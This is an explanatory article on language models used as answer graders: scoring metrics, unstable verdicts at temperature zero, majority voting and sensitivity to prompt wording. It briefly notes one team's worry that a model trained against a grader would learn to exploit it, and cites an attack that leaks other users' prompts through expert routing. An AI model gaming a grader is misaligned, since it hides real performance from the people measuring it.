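# Using general-purpose language models as graders: prompt sensitivity and unstable verdicts in answer checking

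## How a general language model checks an answer

Answer checking means deciding whether a response to a question is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer, which is the answer the question's setters accept as correct. Developers of large language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have to check many answers, both to compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to train models by rewarding right answers. A single table in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) required some 36,000 verdicts, because it covers 13 models on 400 olympiad problems, with eight attempts at each problem for most models.

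Having human experts mark a language model's answers is slow and expensive, so another language model often does it. This is usually a general-purpose model that has not been trained for grading and works from written instructions, called a prompt. Such a model is called a grader, and the label or score it returns is its verdict. Graders are convenient and often accurate, but their verdict on the same response can change when someone reruns the prompt, rewords the instructions, or asks for the reply in a different format.

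### The task and its two steps

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write answer checking as a function E. It takes a question q, a response r and a reference answer a, and it equals 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. They then split the function into two steps:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

The inner function, ε, extracts the final answer from the response. The outer function, ψ, checks whether that answer is equivalent to the reference. Two labels do not cover every case. VerifierBench, an answer-checking benchmark that Liu, Liu and colleagues released in *CompassVerifier* (2025), has a third label, "invalid", for truncated or repetitive responses, refusals, and faulty questions.

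Finding the final answer is routine in a one-line reply but harder in the output of current reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. That working contains intermediate results, abandoned attempts and answers that the model later takes back. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, ε scores every candidate answer in the response by how well it suits the question and keeps the highest-scoring one.

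Evaluations differ in whether a program or the grader locates the final answer. In *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics, the model under test must end with a line that begins "FINAL ANSWER:", but three graders each receive the whole response and locate the answer themselves. In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025), a program extracts the answer for one mathematics benchmark, and the grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives only the two expressions to compare. If the program extracts the wrong line, the grader cannot detect the error from its input.

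The second step can be hard even when both answers are short. Luong and colleagues give the example of a reference answer of (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and a response of "all real numbers except −4", which describe the same set but share almost no characters. Competent people also disagree about whether some pairs match, such as a rounded number and an exact one, and in those cases a checker can do no better than follow the convention someone chose for it.

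### Rules, graders and trained checkers

The oldest kind of checker is a rule-based program that extracts the final answer with a text pattern, such as whatever follows "The answer is", and compares it with the reference by string matching or computer algebra. It takes very little compute, returns the same verdict every time, and is nearly always right when it accepts an answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's responses to questions from four mathematics collections. On every collection, about 99% or more of the acceptances were right. The rejections were much less reliable. The simplest checker, which mostly matches strings, accepted 86% of the correct responses on average, and the two that can parse mathematical notation accepted 92% and 93%. On a collection of general science questions,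 the three accepted only 35%, 58% and 47% of the correct responses, respectively.

The answers that rules reject are often ordinary. Huang and colleagues show a checker rejecting 45° where the reference had π/4, in a question that asked for an angle. *TinyV* (2025), which sorts such errors into types, lists a stray space in "f(x) = 2 x" and a plus sign before an infinity symbol. The losses also grew when stronger models wrote the responses, apparently because those models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated to write. All these percentages depend on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues took as the truth after finding close agreement between it and two human annotators on 1,000 responses.

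Graders came into use because of those lost answers. Before, benchmark designers could avoid the problem only by choosing questions whose answers a program can compare, such as plain numbers, which excludes much of mathematics and most of the other sciences. A grader needs no list of permitted forms, since it can read "all real numbers except −4" much as a person does. The practice dates from 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 choose between chatbot replies and found that its choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. Most of their questions had no right answer, but one of their three proposed set-ups gave the model a reference solution, and answer checking with a grader developed from that set-up.

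The flexibility of a language model can also make it too lenient as a grader. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared several rule-based checkers with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the same answers. The rules rejected equivalent answers because of their form, while o3 gave credit to sets that were only partly right. The two methods tend to make opposite errors, so several recent projects combine them. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) accepts exact matches on search questions and uses a grader only for answers that fail to match.

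A third kind of checker, the trained checker, is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of right and wrong answers. xVerify and CompassVerifier are two families of trained checkers. The xVerify models range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the smallest needs far less computing power than a leading general model. Trained checkers can perform much better than rules. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested both on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted as correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them and a trained checker accepted 78.7%. These figures measure agreement with Gemini, which is only a stand-in for correctness.

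*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark, also checks answers with rules first, using a separate rule for each of nine answer types, and sends the answers that fail to a language-model grader. Because the grader sees only rejected answers, it can correctly accept an answer the rules wrongly rejected, or mistakenly accept a wrong one, but it can't reverse a mistaken acceptance by the rules. This matters little as long as the rules almost never accept a wrong answer. The team turns the grader off when the verdicts serve as training rewards, for fear that the model being trained would learn to exploit it.

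### Inside a grading prompt

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark, includes the prompt that instructs GPT-5 to grade short answers to olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. The prompt is about two hundred words long and is typical of current practice.

It opens with a role: the model is grading an attempted answer to a science olympiad problem and should do so "strictly, but fairly". Next come the criteria. An answer is correct if it fully matches the reference or is otherwise equivalent, and the prompt lists what may count, including a rearranged algebraic expression, a number that agrees after rounding to one decimal place (6.69 and 6.7), another name for the same compound, and the same quantity in other units. The third part holds the materials, which are the problem, the reference answer and the attempted answer, with rows of asterisks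 between them. The last part fixes the reply. The grader has to reason step by step and then write "VERDICT: CORRECT" or "VERDICT: INCORRECT" on the final line, where a program can pick it up. A reply from which the program can read no verdict is a parse failure. (For longer research questions the benchmark replaces the reference answer with a rubric, a written list of criteria worth ten points in all.)

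In one sample problem that illustrates the prompt, two masses, M₁ and M₂, circle their common centre of mass at a distance R from each other. The coordinates rotate with the masses and have their origin at that centre, with M₁ on the left and M₂ on the right. The task is to find the point on the negative x-axis where a third mass can stay at rest. The answer must be in terms of R and α, to first order in α, where α is M₂'s share of the total mass. The reference answer is (−R[1 + (5/12)α], 0).

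Suppose a response ends, after a page of algebra, with "x ≈ −R(12 + 5α)/12". The grader first has to identify this line as the final answer, rather than one of the cruder approximations above it, and then compare it with the reference answer. Dividing through by 12 gives −R(1 + 5α/12), so the x-coordinates agree. The response gives no second coordinate, but the problem fixes it at zero, so the verdict should be "correct". A string comparison would have failed at the first character, and a computer algebra program that expects a pair of coordinates may well reject a single expression.

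Suppose the response instead ends with "the mass sits at a distance R(1 − 7α/12) from M₁, on the side away from M₂". This is the correct point, since M₁ lies at −αR and −αR − R(1 − 7α/12) = −R(1 + 5α/12). But it looks wrong because no rearrangement turns 7/12 into 5/12, so the grader must work out from the problem where M₁ is to see the match. It must also decide whether to accept a distance when the problem asked for coordinates, which the instruction "strictly, but fairly" does not settle.

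Small changes to such a prompt can remove information the grader needs. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reuses the FrontierScience prompt and keeps the criteria almost word for word, but the version it prints omits the problem and requires only a YES or NO. It also uses the model under test as the grader. With that prompt, the second response above is unlikely to be marked correct, because the input doesn't give the position of M₁. The GPT-4.1 prompt in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* is different too, permitting only trivial simplifications. Scores that seem to come from the same benchmark may therefore reflect different grading standards.

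### Counting the errors

To say how good a grader is, one compares its verdicts with those of careful human markers. Suppose that a grader marks 100 responses, 60 of them correct and 40 wrong, with this result:

| | Grader: "correct" | Grader: "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Response is wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The 4 wrong answers that the grader marked correct are false accepts, and the 6 correct answers that it marked wrong are false rejects. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 54 + 36 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of acceptances that are right, 54 of 58, or 93%, and it falls when false accepts rise. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepted, 54 of 60, or 90%, and it falls when false rejects rise. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here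 0.92. Rule-based checkers have very high precision and poor recall.

Each of these figures can flatter a bad grader, because some agreement comes about by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were independent. The human markers labeled 60% of the responses "correct" and the grader labeled 58% "correct", so by chance they would agree on "correct" in 0.60 × 0.58 = 34.8% of cases and on "incorrect" in 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8%, a total of 51.6%. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.79. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

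Real graders can do better than this invented one. Luong and colleagues compared their grader, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human experts on 800 solutions. It wrongly accepted 1 solution and wrongly rejected 8, for a precision of 99.8%, a recall of 98.5% and a kappa of about 0.98. However, the team had rewritten many of the problems so that each had a single, simple and unambiguous answer, which removed most of the difficult comparisons.

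### Stability and correctness

None of these measures shows whether a grader would return the same verdict if it ran again. That is a separate property, stability, and a stable grader can still be a poor one. A grader that answers "correct" to everything gives the same verdict however often it runs and however the prompt is worded. On the 100 responses above, it scores 60% accuracy, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.75, which could make it look mediocre, but its kappa is 0. If 90 of the 100 responses had been correct, its accuracy would have been 90% and its F1 0.95, but its kappa would still have been 0.

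Real models can show a milder form of the same fault. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgments. In their task, which is related to answer checking, a model acting as a judge sees two responses to a question and picks the better one without a reference answer. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts; JudgeBench, with 350 items where one response is objectively correct; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. They compared the judges' choices with the labels, repeated runs three to five times on the first two benchmarks, and swapped the order of the responses to see whether judges chose by content or position. All runs used temperature 0, which is meant to suppress random variation.

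On MT-Bench the judges matched the human label in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates how well a judge discriminates, and that this holds for every model they tried, old or new. The gap was 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, and averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

The direction of that finding is sound, but the MT-Bench figure overstates the role of chance. Human labellers on MT-Bench could also call a tie. Norman and colleagues exclude ties from raw agreement, but their numbers are consistent only if they include ties in kappa. They put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, the 84.9% raw agreement of the top judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, would give a kappa of 0.77. They report a kappa of 0.51, which corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67%. Much of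 the gap therefore seems to reflect how badly the judges handle ties. RewardBench is the cleaner test because it has two labels in random order. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a raw agreement of 83% and a kappa of 0.62 there, and chance explains nearly all of the difference.

Rankings did not carry over well between benchmarks either. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness rather than preference.

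A grader can give nearly the same verdicts on every run and still often be wrong. Norman and colleagues measure stability across repeat runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and also reaches 1 at perfect agreement, but can handle more than two runs. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.979 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.978, yet their kappas against the correct labels were 0.29 and 0.84. On MT-Bench, the Qwen model was the most stable judge, at 0.992, but also had the strongest position preference. Over pairs shown in both orders, the share of wins for the response in first place differed from one half by 0.19. On JudgeBench, swapping the two responses changed its choice in 37% of cases, so some of its consistent verdicts reflected the order of the responses.

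A grader that marks one response against a reference answer is not choosing between a first and a second response, so these figures do not apply directly to answer checking. The corresponding fault would be a consistent bias towards "correct" or "incorrect", which repeat runs would not expose because it would be present in every run. Repeat runs can reveal inconsistent verdicts, and this requires no human labels. If two runs of a grader return opposite verdicts on the same response under the same standard, at least one is wrong.

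## Different verdicts from the same prompt

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This random draw is the simplest reason the same prompt can produce different verdicts.

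Suppose a grader replies with a single word, and at temperature T = 1 "CORRECT" has a probability of 0.9 and "INCORRECT" a probability of 0.1. About one run in ten will return "INCORRECT". Lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds of "CORRECT" from 9:1 to 81:1, so about one run in 82 will return "INCORRECT". At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so in principle the verdict never changes.

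Most graders write out some reasoning before the verdict, so chance can affect the outcome long before the verdict itself. For example, one response to the three-mass problem above gave a distance from M₁, while the reference answer gave coordinates. If the grader starts by working out where M₁ is, it will probably find that the two answers match. If it starts by comparing 7/12 with 5/12, it may conclude that they differ, and the rest of its reasoning builds on that. The two runs may reach opposite verdicts, each nearly certain by the last line, so the probability of the final token is a poor guide to how stable the verdict is. Consistent with this, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that verdicts on 400 code patches varied less between runs when the judge did no reasoning.

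Greedy decoding can also return the less common verdict because the reasoning branches. Suppose the reasoning can open in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first opening leads to "incorrect" while the other two lead to "correct". With sampling at T = 1, the grader returns "correct" 60% of the time. With greedy decoding, it always takes the first opening and returns "incorrect".

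### Why temperature zero is not enough

Verdicts can vary even at temperature zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, attributed 38% to 100% of run-to-run variance to sampling, depending on the model. Only one of its 11 models gave fully repeatable scores at temperature zero. The variation not due to sampling has to come from the computation itself.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first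 gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

A token's score depends on a very large number of such additions. The rounding differences are small and matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but near-ties are common in long reasoning. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs produced identical text until the next word could be "have" or "know". One run gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, while the other gave "have" 43.91% and "know" 49.75%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the first run chose "have", the second chose "know", and each continued from a different text.

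To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues gave mathematics and programming problems to four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all with greedy decoding. They used 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (the chips that run the models), two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). For one reasoning model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the responses diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. In BF16, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across set-ups was about 1 percentage point on MATH500 and 9 points on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. The small deviation on MATH500 suggests that most of the divergences there did not change the final answer. FP32 removed nearly all of this variation but doubled memory use and running time.

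These experiments changed the set-up on purpose. When the same prompt sent twice to a commercial service gets different outputs, something on the server must vary. Researchers at Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, attribute the variation to batch size, in an article that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes at length. A server groups incoming requests, the size of the group depends on how busy the service is, and a different size can change the order in which numbers are added. The researchers rejected a popular theory that the variation comes from parallel threads adding to a shared total in whatever order they finish, because a model's ordinary computation usually contains no such step. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's account of the same work, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, and that all 1,000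 matched once the computation no longer depended on batch size. This is good evidence that batch size caused the differences.

Mixture-of-experts models may add another way for other users' requests to affect a verdict. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Under one scheme, expert-choice routing, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch, so a token from one user's prompt can lose its place to a token from another's. In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), some layers left out more than 40% of the tokens. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) showed that an attacker could exploit this competition to learn about other prompts in the batch. We can only guess whether the services that host commercial graders use expert-choice routing.

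The evidence is strongest for rounding and batch size, which experimenters have varied directly. Yuan and colleagues also showed that the type of GPU matters, but it is only an assumption that commercial services send repeats of the same request to different hardware. None of these experiments involved grading, so they show how a verdict could change at temperature zero but not how often it does.

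### Flip rates and majority votes

The flip rate of an item is the share of repeated runs that differ from its most common verdict. If a grader returns "correct" in 45 of 50 runs on one response, the flip rate is 10%. Some researchers instead count the pairs of runs that disagree, which gives a larger number for the same behaviour. If each run has a 0.9 probability of returning "correct", two independent runs disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

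An obvious remedy is to run the grader several times and keep the majority verdict. With five runs, the majority misses the usual verdict only when at least three runs depart from it:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%, down from 10% for a single run. The gain is much smaller on items where the grader is close to evenly split, as the same calculation shows for other probabilities:

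| Probability of the usual verdict | 1 run misses it | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

All these figures are about recovering the grader's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If the grader accepts a wrong response 90% of the time, taking a majority vote of five runs instead of a single run lowers the chance of the right verdict from 10% to 0.9%.

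Voting can still improve overall accuracy on a benchmark. Suppose the usual verdict is right on 90 of 100 responses and every response has a flip rate of 10%. A single run is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and a majority of five is right 89.3% of the time. More votes bring accuracy closer to 90% but never past it. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay audit, reached the same conclusion about averaging repeated scores: "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Voting would have removed almost none of the errors from a judge as repeatable as the Qwen 3 8B model that Norman and colleagues tested.

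Even different models can make the same error. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five leading models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks, then averaged the five marks. When the models had no solution to consult, the average was off by 13% of the available marks. When the team gave them a deliberately false solution, the error rose to 32%, and in some cases all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer. Five runs of a single model are likely to share even more errors.

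Disagreement between models can still help a human decide which marks to check. When the five models marked the same questions without a solution, Yeadon and colleagues found that the 20% on which they differed most contained 59% of the total marking error, so a human could remove more than half of the error by checking a fifth of the work. The method depends on each question having a definite answer. On essays, picking scripts by disagreement did worse than picking them at random.

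### Ten runs at temperature zero

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much judges' verdicts still vary when evaluators take the two usual precautions, fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero. Ayyagari, who works at Google, used four judges on Google's cloud platform: Gemini 2.5 Pro as the principal judge, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. They judged answers from ten models on three benchmarks of open-ended requests. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model and can call a tie. On MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Ayyagari generated the answers once and had each judge assess them ten times, though Sonnet 4.6 did not complete AlpacaEval 2.

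Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts, averaged over all comparisons. For MT-Bench, the verdict is which of two models has the higher score. The MT-Bench column below covers the first of each prompt's two turns.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
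| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

On the two benchmarks with direct comparisons, the rates run from 0.13% to nearly 10%. A minority of comparisons produced all the disagreements. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed, where a coin toss between two verdicts would give 50%. For every judge on both benchmarks, the disagreement rate on unstable comparisons was between 34% and 40%, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons were unstable.

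The effect on Gemini's rankings was small. In all ten runs the same models made up its top one, top three and top five, and no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it. The effect was small because each model's Arena-Hard score averages 500 verdicts, of which about 62 are unstable. Even if each of those were a coin toss between a win and a loss, the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points between runs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, saw similar averaging when they ran two small Qwen judges ten times each. A summary score on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation below 0.003.

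Rankings of closely matched models are less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Haiku, by far the steadiest judge, had a different top five in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts could swap them. Ayyagari also could not statistically separate six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, mainly because the number of prompts was limited. A perfectly repeatable judge would have left just as many pairs unresolved.

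Ayyagari then tested 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, and eight held in every run of every judge that assessed them. Of the three that failed under Gemini, only one changed between runs. Llama 4 Maverick beat Llama 3.3 70B in six of the ten runs, with average win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. In the other two, Gemini ranked the unexpected model higher every time. Across all the judges, Ayyagari attributes only two of the seven failures to instability within a judge, three to judges favouring different models, and two to all the judges contradicting the expectation. Changing the judge therefore upset more orderings than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari chose the 15 orderings, based largely on product tiers and public leaderboards, so the failure rate does not show how many published comparisons would fail.

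Ayyagari did not disable caching, in which a service stores a reply and returns it when the same request comes in again. Caching can only hide variation, so the true flip rates may be higher, and part of the forty-fold gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 could come from differences in caching. Gemini ran with the platform's minimum reasoning allowance of 128 tokens, and it is not known whether a larger allowance would make its verdicts more or less stable. Ayyagari lists rounding, expert routing and hardware changes as possible causes of the variation but did not test them.

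### Fifty trials on close pairs

Sampling produces much higher rates. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two responses to each of 29 tasks. The tasks ranged from writing and coding to mathematics and general knowledge, and each judge saw each pair 50 times at temperature 1. Yagubyan counts departures from the most common verdict, and by that measure the mean flip rate was 13.6%. (Ayyagari's 4.94% for Gemini on Arena-Hard would be roughly 3.5% on this scale.)

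The mean again describes a typical task poorly. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. One task reached 56%, above the 50% maximum for two outcomes, because the judges could also call a tie.

Yagubyan made the test deliberately hard by choosing pairs of responses that were close in quality. Both responses to a task came from capable models, and the judges gave them average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when scoring each response separately. Pairs with an obvious winner would produce fewer flips. Both judges came from the same provider, so the results may not hold for other companies' models.

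The trials were not exact repeats, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between trials. Some unknown part of the 13.6% therefore comes from position preference and would not appear if the same prompt ran twice.

The same doubt applies to Yagubyan's temperature-zero test, which repeated the comparisons ten times per task. The flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's hardware and batching. But GPT-4.1-mini was unstable on only seven tasks, one of which had a flip rate of 50%. If the order was shuffled in this test too, a fully repeatable judge with a strong position preference could produce an even split like that. Ayyagari's main test kept the order fixed, so it is the better evidence that verdicts vary at temperature zero.

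Yagubyan also estimated how many votes a reliable verdict needs by drawing random samples from the 50 trials and checking how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time, while three votes were enough for 90% agreement and 11 for 95%. If every task had a flip rate of 13.6%, five votes would give 98% agreement. More are needed because the instability is concentrated in a minority of tasks, where extra votes raise agreement slowly. For the 15 tasks with flip rates of 10% or more, 15 votes gave 90% agreement, and even 50 did not reach 95%.

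These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan calls departures from that majority "incorrect outcomes" and estimates about 14 of them in a 100-question benchmark. But the experiment has no ground-truth labels, so some of the departures may have been the better verdicts.

### Repeat runs when there is a right answer

Neither study gave the judge a reference answer, and having one should make verdicts more consistent. A judge choosing between two good replies has little basis for preferring either, so a small change in its reasoning can change its choice. By contrast, a grader comparing an answer of 42 with a reference of 42 should almost always reach the same verdict. In answer checking, the verdict is uncertain mainly when it is debatable whether two forms are equivalent, or when their equivalence is hard to recognize. The flip rate should therefore depend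 heavily on how many such answers a benchmark contains.

The closest available repeat-run data come from Yeadon and colleagues, who marked their 1,151 physics questions five times at temperature zero. The standard deviation of a question's mark across the five runs averaged between 0.015 and 0.052 marks. Marks are whole numbers, so a question has a standard deviation of 0.4 if one run in five differs by one mark. If every unstable question followed that pattern, between 4% and 13% of the questions were unstable, and the flip rate was roughly 1% to 3%. Essays marked out of 100 were far less stable, and only about 10% received the same mark in every run.

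That estimate applies only indirectly to answer checking. The study covers marking with and without a supplied solution, and most questions are short, worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, wrote the answers, so equivalences that are hard to judge are probably rarer than in a current reasoning model's answers to olympiad problems.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives a higher figure for a related task, checking whether a model's evaluations agree with its own generated answers. Across 200 items, each run five times with identical prompts and settings, 7.7% of runs differed from the item's most common outcome (the flip rate). Newer models are also inconsistent. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), where graders award percentage scores, three scores of the same project differed by almost 2 points on average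 for GPT-6 Sol and by 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash.

The ranges are wide enough that anyone who relies on a grader should measure its flip rate on their own questions. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, which give a fair average over a large benchmark but reveal little about any one response. If a grader departs from its usual verdict on an item 10% of the time, five runs will all agree 59% of the time, and ten runs 35% of the time. The share of items that appear unstable therefore rises with the number of runs, so two studies can compare that share only if they used the same number of runs. The expected share of pairs of runs that disagree is the same for two runs as for fifty, so studies can compare it even if they used different numbers of runs.

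## Different verdicts from a reworded prompt

Two teams can give the same grader the same question, response and reference answer, and intend the same standard, but word the instruction differently. The grader computes its token scores from the whole prompt, so a new wording shifts them all a little, including the scores that decide the verdict. Suppose a grader at temperature zero gives "CORRECT" a probability of 0.55 and "INCORRECT" 0.45. If a rewording multiplies the odds of "INCORRECT" by 1.5, its probability rises to 0.55 and the verdict changes. If "INCORRECT" had started at 0.05, the same shift would have raised it only to 0.07, leaving the verdict unchanged.

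Rewording should therefore change verdicts mostly on borderline responses, where repeat runs also disagree. But a majority vote over repeats of one prompt does not help, because the majority verdict may differ under another wording. Yagubyan found that a second template changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases.

Some rewordings also change the task. An instruction to grade "strictly, but fairly" sets a different standard from one to permit only trivial simplifications, and a good grader should respond to the difference. A test of sensitivity to wording therefore has to keep the meaning fixed, and checking whether verdicts change when the meaning does requires a separate test.

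### Separating wording from noise

Wording sensitivity is the agreement between verdicts under two wordings minus the agreement between two runs of the same wording. The result is normally negative, and its size is how much the rewording reduces agreement.

The subtraction is necessary because noise alone produces disagreement. Two runs of the grader that returns "correct" with probability 0.9 disagree 18% of the time with the same wording. If runs with different wordings disagree just as often, the rewording has added no disagreement.

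More generally, let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings. A run of one wording agrees with a run of the other with probability Σ pₖqₖ, while two runs of the same wording agree with probability Σ pₖ² or Σ qₖ². Subtracting the average of the last two gives

Σ pₖqₖ − ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²) = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

This is zero only if the two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities.

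In a noisy grader, the subtraction can also hide a real effect. Suppose a rewording reverses the usual verdict on 20 of 100 responses, and random variation then swaps any single verdict with the probability in the first column:

| Chance of a random swap | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, two wordings | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
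| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The rewording has the same effect in every row, but the measured loss falls from 0.20 to 0.03 because rewording can reduce agreement only slightly when a grader's verdicts already change often between repeats. In this example, the measured loss equals the true loss times 2R − 1, where R is the agreement between repeats.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, observed this with a real model. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the coherence of summaries, first through a direct connection at temperature zero and then through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. In the harness, agreement between repeats fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and agreement between wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. Measured wording sensitivity fell from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the model had become less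 consistent in both respects. The team therefore interprets a result only if repeats agree at least 90% of the time. In the example above, that rule would limit the shrinkage to a fifth.

### JudgeSense

JudgeSense is a benchmark of 880 items with human labels, divided into four tasks. A judge decides whether a statement is true (250 items), rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250), picks the more relevant of two passages (250), or picks the better of two chatbot responses (130). For each task the team wrote five instructions meant to ask for the same thing, and each item comes with two of them. One pair for the true-or-false task is:

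- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

Each judge saw each item under both wordings, and then again with each wording unchanged. The 25 judges came from eight developers, and all but one ran at temperature zero. The table shows the average loss of agreement among judges whose repeats agreed often enough:

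| Task | Judges | Loss of agreement | Standard error | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 19 | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality (yes or no) | 24 | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference (A or B) | 20 | 0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Relevance (A or B) | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 | No |

Models from one developer tend to behave alike. Seven of the 25 judges are Alibaba's, and they probably share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than seven unrelated models would. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore cluster the standard errors by developer, which makes them about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger.

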